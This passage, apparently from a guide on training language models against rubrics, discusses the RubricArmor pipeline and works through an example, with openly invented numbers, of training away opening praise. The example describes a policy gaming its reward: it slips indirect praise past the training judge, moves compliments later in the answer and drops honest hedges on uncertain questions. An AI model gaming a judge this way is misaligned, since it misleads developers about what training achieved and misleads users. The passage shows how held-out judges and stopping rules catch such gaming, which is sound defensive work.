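In RubricArmor, the same model serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a defect it misses could get past all four stages. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can carry over into the revised rubric. The judge that applied the criteria usually came from a different model family, but they also tested GPT-4.1 as the repairer with the related GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Accuracy still rose by 2.3 to 3.2 points on the three groups of tests, so repair can help even when the two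 models are related. Those tests covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, safety and chat, where many faults are easier to agree on than flattery.

The safest way to revise style rules is to have a person approve each change, which is feasible when there are only a few rules. The developer should not use feedback from the held-out judge to repair the rubric. Doing so indirectly trains the policy against that judge, and the developer then needs another judge for the final test.

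### A worked example for "no opening praise"

Suppose a developer trains a model against a rule that a response's first two sentences contain no compliment. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Each check uses 500 ordinary prompts and 200 questions on which experts are uncertain. The held-out judge counts compliments after the second sentence. "Preferred" is the share of comparisons, judged without the rubric, in which the policy beats the starting model.

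Under the developer's stopping rule, a check fails if later compliments have risen, or hedges on uncertain questions have fallen, by more than ten percentage points since the run began. After two failures in a row, the run ends and the developer restores the last checkpoint that passed.

| Step | Opening praise, training judge | Opening praise, held-out judge | Later compliments | Hedges on uncertain questions | Words | Preferred | Decision |
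|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 59% | 10% | 62% | 180 | – | Record the baseline |
| 100 | 29% | 31% | 11% | 61% | 178 | 55% | Continue |
| 200 | 10% | 12% | 13% | 60% | 176 | 60% | Continue and save the checkpoint |
| 300 | 4% | 7% | 22% | 58% | 181 | 58% | First failure: read the later compliments |
| 400 | 2% | 7% | 34% | 47% | 190 | 52% | Second failure: stop and restore step 200 |
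| 300, revised | 5% | 6% | 7% | 61% | 175 | 62% | Continue |
| 400, revised | 2% | 3% | 4% | 60% | 174 | 63% | End the run and test on fresh prompts |

By the training judge's count, step 400 of the first run is the best so far. But the held-out judge finds no improvement on opening praise since step 300, so the developer reads the answers on which the judges disagree. Many begin with lines like "Few people think to ask this", which the training judge doesn't count as praise. The rise in later compliments shows that the policy has also moved praise from the opening to later in the answer. With 200 questions, the fall in hedges from 62% to 47% is too large to be chance, but the earlier fall to 58% could easily be.

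The developer restores the checkpoint from step 200, extends the rule to the whole answer, adds examples of indirect praise to the judge's instructions, and tells the judge not to mark down expressions of doubt. The columns still count the same things after the revision, so the developer can use them, but not the rewards, to compare the two runs.

These prompts don't include requests for feedback, where a compliment may be the correct answer. Before release, the developer should give the starting model and the final policy the same set of good essays and count how often each says the essay is good. If that share drops from 70% to 30%, even the revised run has failed.
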